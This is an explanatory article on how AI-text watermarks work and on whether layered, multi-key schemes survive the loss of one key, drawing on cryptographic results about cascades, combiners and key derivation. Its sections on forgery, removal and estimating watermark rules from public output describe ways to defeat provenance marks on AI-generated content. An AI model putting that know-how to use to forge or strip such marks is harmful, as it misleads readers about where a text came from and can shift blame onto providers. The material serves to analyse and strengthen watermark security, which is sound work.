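# Losing one key in a layered scheme: what cryptography shows, and whether it holds for AI watermarks

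## Keys, watermarks and what it means to lose a key

A digital watermark is a hidden pattern that the maker of a text, image or recording puts into the work so that someone who knows what to look for can later tell where it came from. Companies that run large AI models now watermark much of what those models produce. A secret number, the watermark key, determines which pattern the generator leaves, and a detector needs the same key to test for it. A reader without the key sees ordinary text or an ordinary picture.

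As a precaution against losing a key, a provider can mark its model's output with more than one. Suppose it uses three secret keys and an outsider obtains one of them. The outsider can now write a text and give it that key's pattern, so the provider needs the other two keys to tell its own texts from the fake. In cryptography, layered schemes generally allow this if the keys are independent, meaning that knowing some of them tells you nothing useful about the others. It is less clear that watermark keys are independent in practice, because a watermark has to leave a measurable trace in text that anyone can read.

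### Secret keys and the functions that use them

A secret key is a random string of bits, long enough that nobody can try all the possibilities. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the principle that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. This is practical because many people learn a system's design, and a provider can replace a key more quickly than a design.

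Watermark designers broadly accept the principle. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a watermarking system as one whose algorithms may be public while only the trusted parties that embed and verify the mark know the key. Google DeepMind followed the principle when it released the code for SynthID-Text, its watermark for language models, in 2024. Hugging Face's announcement of the release, *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), tells developers to keep the settings that hold their keys private, since others could otherwise replicate the mark.

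The key is used in a keyed pseudorandom function, which takes the key and an input, such as a few words of text, and returns a number. The same key and input always give the same number, but to anyone without the key the numbers look random. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely for SynthID-Text. No efficient computation can distinguish the function, under a randomly chosen key, from one picked at random among all functions with the same possible inputs and outputs. Someone who sees the function's values on a thousand inputs therefore gets no useful help in predicting its value on a new one, and cannot work out the key. The guarantee does not cover inputs whose values the person has already seen. This matters a good deal for watermarks, because anyone who learns the value for one input knows it for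 as long as the key stays in use.

### How a key marks text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and a random draw picks the next one. Often several tokens would do about equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally an arbitrary random number settles the choice, but a watermarked model uses the key and the few preceding words instead. A detector that has the key can work out which tokens it would have favoured at each point and measure how often the text matches.

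The version that is easiest to follow uses a green list, the set of tokens that the key favours at a given point. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced it, and *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) still uses a variant as one of three representative watermark families. For each new token the generator does the following:

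1. It feeds the key and the preceding token, or the last few tokens, into the pseudorandom function.
2. It uses the resulting number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from those probabilities. The new token changes the context, so the next step has a fresh pair of lists.

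With δ = 2, a green token and a red token that the model gave equal probability end up at odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of green. A red token that started at 99.9 per cent stays above 99 per cent. The watermark is therefore stronger where several tokens are plausible and nearly vanishes where one is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Detection does not require the model. The detector recomputes the lists from the key and the text and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

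z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would give, in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate it with a passage of 36 tokens and γ = 0.25. A writer who knew nothing of the lists would hit a green token about 9 times. The watermarked passage had 28. The difference is 19, the standard deviation is √6.75 or about 2.6, and z comes to about 7.3. (The paper prints 7.4, with a probability of roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ that chance alone would produce such a count.) A detector that flags everything above z = 4 has a false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags, of about 3 in 100,000. At that threshold, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, it caught 98.4 per cent of 507 watermarked passages of about 200 tokens and raised no false alarm. The misses were mostly passages with little freedom of choice, such as memorised text and standard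 date formats.

Keyed sampling, the other main approach, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key to choose each token. Both approaches date from the months around ChatGPT's release, and *TextSeal* (2026) traces keyed sampling to work by Scott Aaronson and a colleague. Anthropic compares the method to a board game in which the players take their dice rolls from the digits of pi. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether the game used it. In SynthID-Text, the generator draws a set of candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them, using keyed scores to decide the matches in each layer. Averaged over the keyed numbers, every token keeps its original probability, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains for keyed sampling in general. That average is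 taken over many contexts. With one fixed key and one fixed context, the draw still favours particular tokens, and a detector needs this bias to find the watermark. Readers do not seem to notice the watermark. When Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from Google's Gemini, the rates of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

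### Forgery and removal

An opponent may try to forge a watermark, which means making content that the provider did not generate pass as watermarked by the provider. An opponent may also try to remove a watermark, so that watermarked content passes as unmarked. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, describe a forger who produces hateful or violent text with some other model and adds a provider's mark, so that the provider takes the blame. Removal instead harms the reader, who loses a sign that a machine wrote the text.

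A watermark can resist forgery well but removal poorly, or the reverse. Cao and colleagues therefore treat security, their term for resistance to forgery, separately from robustness, the mark's ability to survive editing and deliberate removal. They point out that a robust mark is no use as evidence if outsiders can copy it onto other images.

Keeping the key secret matters much more for preventing forgery than for preventing removal. Removal often needs no key at all, and Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much knowing the red and green lists would help an opponent remove a watermark, using a strict version of their scheme in which half the vocabulary is green and the generator never picks a red token. If an opponent who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text, they can cause up to 400 violations of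 that rule, which still leaves z at about 6.3, well above the detection threshold. An opponent who doesn't know the lists causes about 200 violations on average, which leaves z near 19. The key therefore makes each edit about twice as damaging. It helps a forger far more because the scheme is symmetric, meaning that the same key is used to produce and detect the watermark, so anyone given a copy for detection could also use it for forgery.

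The low false-positive rate does not protect against forgery. The figure of 3 in 100,000 assumes that the writer did not know the lists, but a forger knows some or all of them. A high z then shows only that the text matches the key.

A provider would like its watermark to be unforgeable, which Aremu and colleagues define in the usual cryptographic way. An opponent without the key may send the watermarked model as many queries as an efficient algorithm can manage. The watermark is unforgeable if this opponent has only a negligible chance of producing a text that passes the detector and that the model did not return. Green-list watermarks have no such guarantee. Aremu and colleagues class them as heuristic schemes, which providers favour because they are simple, fast and robust.

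### Three ways to use several keys

A provider with several keys can use them in a watermark stack, which puts several keyed watermarks into the same piece of content. *A Nested Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stack of two. The generator embeds both watermarks as it writes, each under its own key, and the detector checks the finished text with each key in turn and reports the two results separately.

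A key pool is a set of keys from which the provider draws one at random for each response, so each text carries a single pattern. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested this in 2023 to hide the lists better. The detector has to try every key and raise its threshold a little, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. Aremu and colleagues also build their defence on a pool, but with a stricter acceptance rule, which sets how many keys, and which ones, must be detected before content counts as genuine.

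If one of four independent keys in a stack leaks, the leak affects every text the provider has ever marked, but each genuine text still carries three other patterns. In a pool of four keys, about three quarters of the texts never used the leaked key and are unaffected. The rest carry only the leaked key's pattern, so nothing in the mark distinguishes them from forgeries made with that key.

The third arrangement puts marks of different kinds on one file. The European Union's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary code that, according to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the code calls for at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, on images, audio, video and text inside a file. The metadata's signature is hard to fake, but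 the metadata is often lost by accident when someone re-saves or uploads a file, while a watermark stays with the picture. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a single layer for it and requires a watermark on any passage longer than 200 tokens. A provider that wants a second mark inside plain text has to add another watermark, so the relation between watermark keys matters more for text than for images.

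### A stolen key and an estimated rule

Key compromise means that someone who should not have a secret key obtains it, or learns enough about it to do what the key allows. In most of cryptography, nearly all cases involve obtaining the key itself, but for watermarks, that kind of partial knowledge matters at least as much.

The familiar way to lose a key is theft, where an intruder copies it from a server or an employee takes it. The thief then knows the key exactly for every context, including contexts that have not yet appeared in any text.

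An outsider can also estimate the rule from outputs without the key. Researchers often call this "watermark stealing", although the key itself is not stolen. The provider publishes watermarked text every day, and the favoured tokens appear in it slightly too often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned in their original paper that an observer with enough text could learn the watermarking rules "even if the underlying key is unknown". This does not break the pseudorandom function, because the key stays secret and so does the function's value in contexts the observer has never seen. The observer gets a partial and error-prone list of the tokens the watermark favours in contexts that recur. That can be enough to forge a watermark, because a detector checks for a surplus of favoured tokens and does not require perfect agreement. In experiments by Aremu and colleagues, attackers without the key got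 harmful text accepted as genuine in up to 87 per cent of attempts against a detector with a single key.

How much an observer can learn depends on how many preceding tokens determine the lists. With one token, a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 50,000 contexts, and common ones come up constantly. With four, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸. Longer contexts are harder to learn but make the mark more fragile, because changing one token scrambles the lists for several tokens after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended two or three tokens for their simple scheme, and Dathathri and colleagues used four in their experiments.

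A scheme with several keys needs different protections against theft and estimation. If a provider generates its keys independently and stores them apart, the theft of one leaves the others as secret as they were. A provider that computes all its keys from a single stored secret is in a weaker position, but it can discover this by examining its own systems. Estimation works from the output, which is affected by every key in use. Even if the keys are generated independently, so that knowing the first doesn't help someone work out the second, the same collection of texts can still reveal information about both. Theft may also show up in an access log, whereas a person who collects outputs looks like any other customer.

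The builders of deployed systems acknowledge the problem. Dathathri and colleagues list "stealing, spoofing and scrubbing attacks" among the limitations of watermarks like theirs. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) include extracting secrets, forging the watermark and evading the detector among the threats to Google's image watermark. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

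### What providers use, and what they have not disclosed

Anthropic announced on August 14, 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The method is a version of SynthID-Text. The mark contains nothing that identifies a user, and it is sparse in code and factual passages, where few words are interchangeable. The detector estimates how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text, which may mean only that Claude translated or heavily edited it. By early December, the list of models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* had grown to 19, including several older ones. The detector was then in private preview for regulators, researchers, media organisations and some businesses.

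Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 and applies a separate SynthID watermark to all its AI-generated images. By May 2026 it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Its public detector, described in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, checks images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. There is no equivalent detector for text, and it has been hard to establish how widely Google watermarks text. In the developer-forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a reply in the summer of 2026 said that text from the Gemini API carried no watermark, but a later correction said that it did.

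The companies have disclosed very little about their keys. Anthropic's announcement refers to "our key" in the singular, which may be only a manner of speaking. Anthropic doesn't disclose there or on its support page how many keys it has, how it stores them or whether it ever changes them. A generator needs the key, or something computed from it, wherever it runs, and watermarked Claude models also run on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has not explained in either document how it protects the key there. Google's May announcement and its SynthID product page don't mention keys, so it is also unclear whether partners such as OpenAI share a key with Google or have their own.

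Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude or Gemini relies on one key, a pool or a stack. Aremu and colleagues, like Kirchenbauer's group before them, worked with openly available models and keys they made themselves. Their success rates apply to Claude or Gemini only to the extent that the undisclosed choices behind those models resemble the ones they tested.

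## Layered encryption when one key is known

The usual way to encrypt a message with more than one key is a cascade. The sender encrypts the message with one cipher and key, then encrypts the result again with a second cipher and key. If the message is m, the ciphertext c is

c = E₂(k₂, E₁(k₁, m))

where E₁ is the first, or inner, cipher and E₂ is the second, or outer, one. The recipient knows both keys and takes the layers off in reverse order. The two ciphers can be different algorithms or the same one.

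An eavesdropper who obtains the outer key k₂ can remove the outer layer. That leaves E₁(k₁, m), the same ciphertext the sender would have produced with the first cipher alone, so the message is safe if that cipher is a good one. An eavesdropper who obtains the inner key k₁ can't use it straight away, because removing the outer layer requires k₂. Whether a good outer cipher keeps the message safe in this case depends on how well it hides the particular inputs that the inner cipher gives it.

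### Why the keys must be independent

All this assumes that neither key helps anyone find the other. Additive stream ciphers show what can happen when one does. Such a cipher expands its key into a long string of random-looking bits, the keystream, and adds it to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Adding the same keystream again restores the message. With two independent keys and keystreams s₁ and s₂, a message m encrypts to m ⊕ s₁ ⊕ s₂, where ⊕ is this bitwise addition. Someone who learns s₁ can cancel it, but that leaves m ⊕ s₂, which is an ordinary encryption of m under the other key.

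If the sender uses the same key for both layers, s₁ equals s₂ and the second layer undoes the first. The sender then transmits the message in the clear. Maurer and Massey (1993), in *Cascade Ciphers*, use this example to explain why no general guarantee can exist for layers whose keys may be related. They reserve the word "cascade" for schemes with independent keys, which the sender picks at random without regard to one another. (In practice a sender may also compute them from a single secret, in a way that an opponent can't distinguish from random choice.)

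Even independent keys can leak together if one machine holds both, because an intruder who takes over that machine gets both. In *Multiple encryption* (2012), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that malware and programming errors threaten most users far more than a broken cipher does, and that layers help against those threats if they run on separate devices of different makes.

### What the theorems guarantee

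Even and Goldreich (1984), in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers*, proved that a cascade is at least as strong as the strongest cipher in it. Their proof is a reduction, which turns any method for breaking the cascade into a method for breaking each of its ciphers. Suppose an attacker can break a cascade of two ciphers: given some messages with their ciphertexts, they can work out the message behind a further ciphertext. To attack the second cipher alone, under a key they don't know, they invent a key for the first cipher, treat the two as a cascade and apply their method. Encrypting the resulting message under the invented key gives them the input to the second cipher. To attack the first cipher alone, they invent a key for the second instead. So if nobody can break one of the ciphers, nobody can break the cascade.

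Maurer and Massey found an unstated assumption in this argument. Real eavesdroppers usually know something about the messages, such as that they are in English, and most successful attacks in codebreaking history have relied on such knowledge. A method for breaking the cascade may rely on it too. But in the artificial cascade used to attack the second cipher, the "message" is made by decrypting something with a made-up key. It won't look like English, so the method may fail. Even and Goldreich's theorem therefore holds only if the eavesdropper can't exploit the statistics of the messages, a condition that Maurer and Massey call "uninterestingly restrictive".

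They support the objection with two ciphers on a four-letter alphabet. Each cipher has two equally likely keys, 0 and 1, and the sender uses a key only once.

| Input | Cipher 1, key 0 | Cipher 1, key 1 | Cipher 2, key 0 | Cipher 2, key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | D |
| B | D | D | D | C |
| C | A | B | A | A |
| D | B | A | B | B |

Suppose the eavesdropper knows that the sender's messages contain only A and B. Cipher 1 always turns A into C and B into D, so it hides nothing. Cipher 2 turns each letter into C or D with equal probability, so it is perfectly secure for these messages. If the sender applies cipher 1 and then cipher 2, cipher 2 receives only C and D, and under either key it turns C back into A and D back into B. Adding cipher 1 therefore removes all the secrecy that cipher 2 provided alone, even though neither key has leaked.

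When the same pair is used with cipher 2 first, cipher 1 receives only C and D, the two letters it encrypts differently under its two keys. Checking all eight combinations of letter and keys shows that an eavesdropper who learns either one of the keys still can't tell an A from a B.

Maurer and Massey's theorem reflects this dependence on order. They proved that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher, whatever the eavesdropper knows about the messages. The proof supposes that the eavesdropper has every key except the first. This can't make the task harder, since the eavesdropper can ignore the extra keys. Using them to strip the outer layers leaves only the first cipher, applied to the sender's actual messages. The extra keys don't help break that cipher, because they are independent of its key and the eavesdropper could have generated others like them. The theorem therefore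 covers the loss of every key but the first, and gives no guarantee if the first key leaks.

The theorem requires that encrypting and decrypting take little computation compared with breaking the cascade, and that the eavesdropper receive ciphertext in complete blocks, the fixed-size units on which many ciphers work. *Cascade Encryption Revisited* (Gaži and Maurer, 2009) summarises the 1993 result as also covering an attacker who obtains only half a block of ciphertext, but the 1993 paper excludes that case for block ciphers.

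Order doesn't matter for stream ciphers, because adding keystream s₁ and then s₂ gives the same result as adding s₂ and then s₁. Either cipher therefore counts as the first, and the combination is at least as strong as the stronger of the two, even if the user doesn't know which one that is. For this reason, Maurer and Massey recommended combining a few keystream generators built on different principles, each with a key of perhaps 100 bits, rather than using one large generator.

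### Why more layers do not add strength in proportion

Under the theorems' conditions, a cascade is no weaker than one good cipher. With some ciphers, encrypting twice is also no stronger than encrypting once, though people who do it often hope for much more. For example, shifting every letter of a message three places along the alphabet and then five more is the same as a single shift of eight. An eavesdropper needs to find only the total, so two layers are as easy to break as one. Mathematicians say that a cipher with this property forms a group, and Green gives several classical examples. The second key still offers some protection if the first is exposed, since someone who learns only that the first shift was three doesn't know the total.

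The best-known case involves the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher from the 1970s with a 56-bit key and 64-bit blocks. Trying every key takes 2⁵⁶ operations, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. Two layers with independent keys have 112 bits of key between them, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed that breaking both takes far fewer than 2¹¹² operations. An attacker who has one message and its ciphertext can search forwards from the message and backwards from the ciphertext, looking for a value that both searches produce. The total is the sum of the operations in the two searches, whereas trying every pair of keys would multiply them. Green puts this total at 2⁵⁷ operations, twice the work of breaking a single layer.

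This meet-in-the-middle attack needs a table with 2⁵⁶ entries, which was impractical to store for decades. In *Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications*, van Oorschot and Wiener (1996) calculated how much work the attack takes with realistic memory. They designed a machine that, with the technology of the time, would have cost $10 million and recovered both keys in about four years. They estimated that double DES has 17 more bits of security than single DES. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so double DES is roughly 130,000 times as hard to break, which is a real gain but a small one for 56 extra bits of key.

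A third layer helps much more. Bellare and Rogaway (2006), in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, proved this in the ideal-cipher model, which treats the cipher as a separate random shuffling of all possible blocks for each key. The attacker can look up what the cipher does to any block under any key, and the model counts only these queries and ignores time and memory. The attacker's task is to tell the cascade from a random shuffling. For a cipher with the dimensions of DES, reaching an advantage of one half takes 2⁵⁵ queries with one layer and about 1.4 times as many with two. With three layers it takes more than 2⁷⁸. (Bellare and Rogaway cite Even and Goldreich's theorem as a guarantee about the weakest cipher in a cascade, but the reduction works for each cipher in turn and so covers the strongest.)

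The paper leaves out a common two-key version of triple encryption, which reuses the first key for the third layer, because comparatively efficient attacks on it exist. Here too, the guarantee depends on independent keys.

Gaži and Maurer found several errors in the 2006 proof, repaired them and extended the result to longer cascades. Their proof guaranteed security up to 2⁸³ queries for five layers of DES, against 2⁷⁸ for three, and the guarantee levelled off as they added more. These figures were lower limits, and the true values turned out to be higher. Mennink and Preneel (2014), in *Triple and Quadruple Encryption*, found the exact value for three layers and proved that a fourth doesn't change it. Dai and Steinberger (2014), in *Tight security bounds for multiple encryption*, then gave a formula for any number of layers. For ℓ layers, a key of κ bits and a block of n bits, the security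 in bits is

κ + min{ κ(ℓ′ − 2)/2, n(ℓ′ − 2)/ℓ′ }

where ℓ′ is ℓ rounded up to an even number. With κ = 56 and n = 64 this gives:

| Layers | Total key length (bits) | Security (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 112 | 56 |
| 3 | 168 | 88 |
| 4 | 224 | 88 |
| 5 | 280 | 98.7 |
| 6 | 336 | 98.7 |

The table also shows that the effect of a leaked key depends on how many layers the cascade has. If the first or last key of a triple cascade becomes known, a double cascade remains and security falls from 88 bits to 56. A four-layer cascade would still have three layers after such a leak, so its security would stay at 88 bits. These figures assume an idealised cipher, and a weakness in DES itself could make the real ones lower.

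Nobody has proved anything comparable for real ciphers. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Security of Cryptographic Protocols and Cryptosystems* (1983), Goldreich wrote that he and Even conjectured that the strength of a cascade grows exponentially with its length, but despaired of proving it. They had good reason, because even a proof that the work of breaking long cascades grows faster than any polynomial would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

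### Robust combiners

Cryptographers now treat cascades as one example of a robust combiner, a method that combines several schemes for the same task into a new one that is secure as long as at least one of the originals is. Hiroka, Kitagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Combiners and Universal Constructions for Quantum Cryptography*, give the example of two public-key encryption schemes that rely on different unproven mathematical assumptions. Nobody can tell which assumption is safer, but a combiner removes the need to choose. A scheme fails if its key leaks, so a robust combiner with independent keys also protects against the loss of a key.

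According to Meier, Przydatek and Wullschleger, cryptographers had used combiners for years before Herzberg and a group led by Danny Harnik formally defined them in the early 2000s. Harnik and colleagues (2005) showed that simple robust combiners exist for private-key encryption, digital signatures and some other tasks, and constructed one for key agreement. Combiners aren't known to exist for every task. Hiroka and colleagues say the problem is still open in classical cryptography for oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender doesn't learn which of several items the receiver took.

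How to combine the schemes depends on what they are supposed to protect. For secrecy, Herzberg proved in *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners* (2002) that a cascade is robust under the usual basic definition, which requires that an attacker who can have any messages encrypted still can't tell which of two messages a given ciphertext contains. The order of the layers no longer matters under this definition, because a cipher must protect every kind of input to satisfy it. Maurer and Massey's cipher 2 would not satisfy it, since it always turns C into A and D into B.

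Herzberg also showed that a cascade is not robust under a stricter definition, in which the attacker may submit other ciphertexts for decryption, including altered copies of the one under attack. Green explains the failure using the example of a strong inner layer that detects all tampering and an outer layer that doesn't. An attacker may be able to change padding in the outer layer without affecting anything inside it, and the recipient then accepts the altered ciphertext. Green considers this harmless in most applications, but it means the cascade lacks a guarantee that the inner layer provides on its own.

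Another of Herzberg's combiners for secrecy splits the message. The sender picks a random string r as long as the message, encrypts m ⊕ r under one key and r under the other, and sends both ciphertexts. Someone who learns one key recovers either r or m ⊕ r, each of which is random on its own. Because both ciphers receive random-looking inputs, the problem with message statistics doesn't arise. The combined ciphertext is twice as long.

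Signatures are meant to stop an opponent from producing a message that passes as genuine. Herzberg's signature combiner signs the message separately under each key, and the recipient accepts it only if every signature verifies. An opponent who has stolen one key still has to forge the other signatures. If the recipient instead accepted any one valid signature, a single stolen key would be enough to forge a message. Applying each key separately would fail for encryption, because the sender would be sending a full copy of the message under each key, and any one key would reveal it.

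Some tasks have two requirements that call for different ways of combining schemes. A commitment scheme, for example, lets a sender fix a value now and reveal it later, like a sealed envelope. It must hide the value until then (hiding) and prevent the sender from changing it (binding). Herzberg showed that a cascade preserves only hiding and side-by-side copies preserve only binding, so he built new combiners from these two constructions to preserve both properties.

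### Joined hash functions

Hash functions have no key, but they are the clearest case of a layered design that proved weaker than expected. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short, fixed-length value that serves as a fingerprint. Finding a collision, meaning two different messages with the same value, should be infeasible. For a good function with n-bit values, it takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, so a good 160-bit function gives 80 bits of security against collisions.

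An obvious way to strengthen the fingerprint is to compute two different hash functions and write their values one after the other. Two 160-bit values make 320 bits, but Joux (2004), in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, proved that finding a collision takes only slightly more than 2⁸⁰ attempts. Cryptographers had widely believed it would take about 2¹⁶⁰ if the two functions were independent. Most hash functions process a message block by block, and for such a function, finding 2ᵗ messages that all share one value takes only about t times as much work as finding two. A large enough set of these messages will very probably contain two that also collide under the second function. This holds even if the second function is perfectly random, so it doesn't depend on a hidden relation between the two. Adding a third function makes collisions only a little harder to find.

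Two joined hash functions still resist collisions as long as either one does, because a collision for the pair must be a collision for both. Joux disproved only the belief that their strengths multiply.

Pairing two hash functions does not even guarantee protection against the failure of one when the goal is to stop anyone from recovering a message from its hash value. Joux points out that if there are few enough possible messages, and someone finds a shortcut for recovering them from one function's values, they can use the other function just to check the answer. The pair is then as weak as its weaker function, because both functions' values are visible and each gives information about the same message. In a cascade, by contrast, the eavesdropper never sees the output of the inner layer.

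Joux examined several published schemes that joined hash values or relied on the difficulty of finding many colliding messages. His method undermined the general principle but broke none of these schemes, each of which withstood it for a different technical reason.

### Combining old and new key exchange

The most prominent robust combiners in current use protect internet connections against future quantum computers. Two computers that want to communicate privately must first agree on a secret key over a public channel, which they can do with a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM). A large quantum computer could break the older methods of agreeing on a key. The newer methods, such as the standard ML-KEM, resist all known quantum attacks, but cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in them. A hybrid runs an old method and a new one side by side and computes a single key from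 both results. X-Wing, for example, pairs ML-KEM with X25519, a widely used classical method.

NIST completed its recommendations on key encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs), including hybrids, in September 2025, in *SP 800-227*. Its central advice, quoted in the discussion thread *SP 800-227 is published*, is that a well-made combination should keep the security properties of its components, and that this "crucially depends" on how the designer combines the keys. NIST encourages methods that preserve security against stronger attackers who can submit ciphertexts for decryption. *Hybrid PQ/T Key Encapsulation Mechanisms*, a technical draft by Connolly, Barnes and Grubbs (2026), sets out general constructions with strong security as long as either component is secure.

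Panja, Sharifian and colleagues (2024), in *CCA-Secure Hybrid Encryption in Correlated Randomness Model and KEM Combiners*, analyse two existing methods of combining component keys. The simplest method, adding the keys together bit by bit, is enough against an attacker who only sees keys and ciphertexts from other sessions, but not against one who can also submit their own ciphertexts. The other method applies a pseudorandom function to each component key and the ciphertexts of all the other components, then adds the outputs. Each component's contribution therefore depends on the ciphertexts that accompany it. If an attacker replaces one of them, the recipient computes an unrelated key that doesn't help the attacker find the original. Panja and colleagues proved that this method preserves security against both kinds of attacker.

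### Secrecy and recognition

Cascades and hybrid key exchange succeed if an opponent who has one key still can't read the message. With a watermark, the text is public, and the provider instead wants to recognise it and prevent forgery. The most similar combiner is a set of signatures that must all verify. That combiner works because even a large collection of genuine signatures doesn't usefully help an opponent sign a new message, whereas a collection of marked texts does help someone forge a green-list watermark. One watermark also can't cover another the way an outer cipher covers an inner one, because all the keys in a watermark stack act on the same words.

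## How keys are derived and kept apart

The guarantees for cascades require independent keys. The simplest way to get them is to draw each key at random and store them all. An organisation with many keys often prefers to store a single master key and compute the others from it as needed, because one secret is easier to guard and back up than a thousand. The computed keys always depend on the master key, but with a suitable formula they can still be independent of one another for practical purposes.

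### What independence means

In group messaging, several people share one key and replace it whenever someone joins or leaves. Former members still know the old keys, and any key may leak, so cryptographers needed an exact definition of key independence. *Group Key Agreement Efficient in Communication* (Kim, Perrig and Tsudik, 2003) defines it to mean that an eavesdropper who knows any set of the group's keys cannot discover any of the others. The paper also defines two narrower properties for someone who knows a consecutive run of keys. One protects earlier keys and the other protects later ones, and a scheme can have either without the other.

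Kim and colleagues point out that requiring an eavesdropper to be "unable to discover" a key is fairly weak, because it allows part of the key to leak. An eavesdropper who learns half the bits of a 256-bit key still can't work out the rest, but only 128 bits remain secret. Kim and colleagues therefore prove that their own protocol provides a stronger kind of secrecy, in which the eavesdropper can't distinguish the group's key from a random number.

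Atallah, Blanton and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic and Efficient Key Management for Access Hierarchies*, define both levels for organisations in which each class of staff has a key and can compute the keys of the classes below it. The stronger level, key indistinguishability, takes the form of a game between an opponent and a referee:

1. The referee sets up the scheme and gives the opponent all the public information.
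2. The opponent names as many classes as it likes and receives their secrets.
3. The opponent names a target class whose key those secrets shouldn't yield. The referee tosses a coin and hands over either the real key or a random string of the same length.
4. The opponent may ask for more secrets, except those of the target and the classes above it, and then guesses which of the two it received.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the scheme passes if no efficient opponent can do better by more than a negligible amount. At the weaker level, security against key recovery, the opponent wins only by producing the target key itself.

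The simpler of the two schemes in the paper shows how a key can satisfy the weaker definition and fail the stronger one. For each pair of classes i and j, with j directly below i, the organisation publishes the value

y = kⱼ ⊕ F(kᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where F is a pseudorandom function, ℓⱼ is a public label for class j and ⊕ is bitwise addition. Staff in class i compute F(kᵢ, ℓⱼ) and add it to y, which gives them kⱼ. An opponent who has only the lower key kⱼ can't compute kᵢ. But if someone hands them a string that may or may not be kᵢ, they can put it into the formula and see whether it fits. They can recognise the key without being able to find it. Atallah and colleagues repair this in a second scheme by computing two separate values from each class's secret. One encrypts the class's data and the other serves only to derive keys further down.

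The weaker definition isn't enough for watermark keys, because a forger doesn't need the whole key. The stronger definition covers only what an attacker can learn about one key from another, not what they can learn from the marked texts.

Both definitions assume an opponent with limited computing power. Cafaro, Civino and Masucci (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Two Security Notions for Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes*, study the version that would hold against unlimited power. They write H(K) for the entropy of a key, which is an opponent's uncertainty about it in bits, and require that

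H(K | S) = H(K)

where S stands for all the secrets the opponent has legitimately or otherwise obtained from classes that have no right to K. Learning S then leaves the opponent exactly as uncertain as before. Cafaro and colleagues prove that in any such scheme the keys are statistically independent, so their total entropy is the sum of the separate entropies. This has an awkward consequence for master keys. If one secret determines every key, it must contain at least as much entropy as all of them together, so ten random 256-bit keys would need a master key of at least 2,560 bits. Anyone who wants to compute many keys from one short secret has to settle for security against opponents with limited computing power, which is also what ordinary encryption offers.

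### Many keys from one master key

The standard method uses a pseudorandom function F and a distinct public label for each key. From a master key K, the owner computes

kᵢ = F(K, labelᵢ)

with labels such as "text", "image" and "audio". Suppose an opponent obtains the text and image keys. If the opponent could use them to distinguish the audio key from a random string, they could also distinguish F from a random function, which no efficient method can do. The opponent can't work back to K either, since K would give them the audio key at once.

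A leaked derived key therefore does not expose the other derived keys. Someone who obtains the master key, however, can compute all of them by applying F to each label, because the labels are public or easy to guess. This includes keys the owner has not yet computed, such as the key for a "video" label introduced the following year.

A derived key can serve as the master key for another level. Atallah and colleagues give an example with four classes, in which class 1 can compute the keys of classes 2 and 3, and each of those can compute the key of class 4. Losing the first key exposes all four. Losing the second also exposes the fourth, but not the third, because the published value for class 3 hides its key behind a number that only someone with the first key can compute. With such a hierarchy, owners can keep the top key offline and give each department or machine only the keys it needs.

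Keys in daily use are more likely to leak than the secrets used to derive them. Cafaro and colleagues discuss a stricter security definition, proposed by Freire, Paterson and Poettering, in which the opponent also receives the data keys of classes above the target. A scheme that keeps data keys separate from derivation secrets can meet this definition, but the simpler scheme of Atallah's group uses the upper data key as the derivation secret. Freire's group argued that the new definition was strictly stronger than the original one against opponents with limited computing power. Cafaro's group proved that the two definitions are equivalent against opponents with unlimited computing power.

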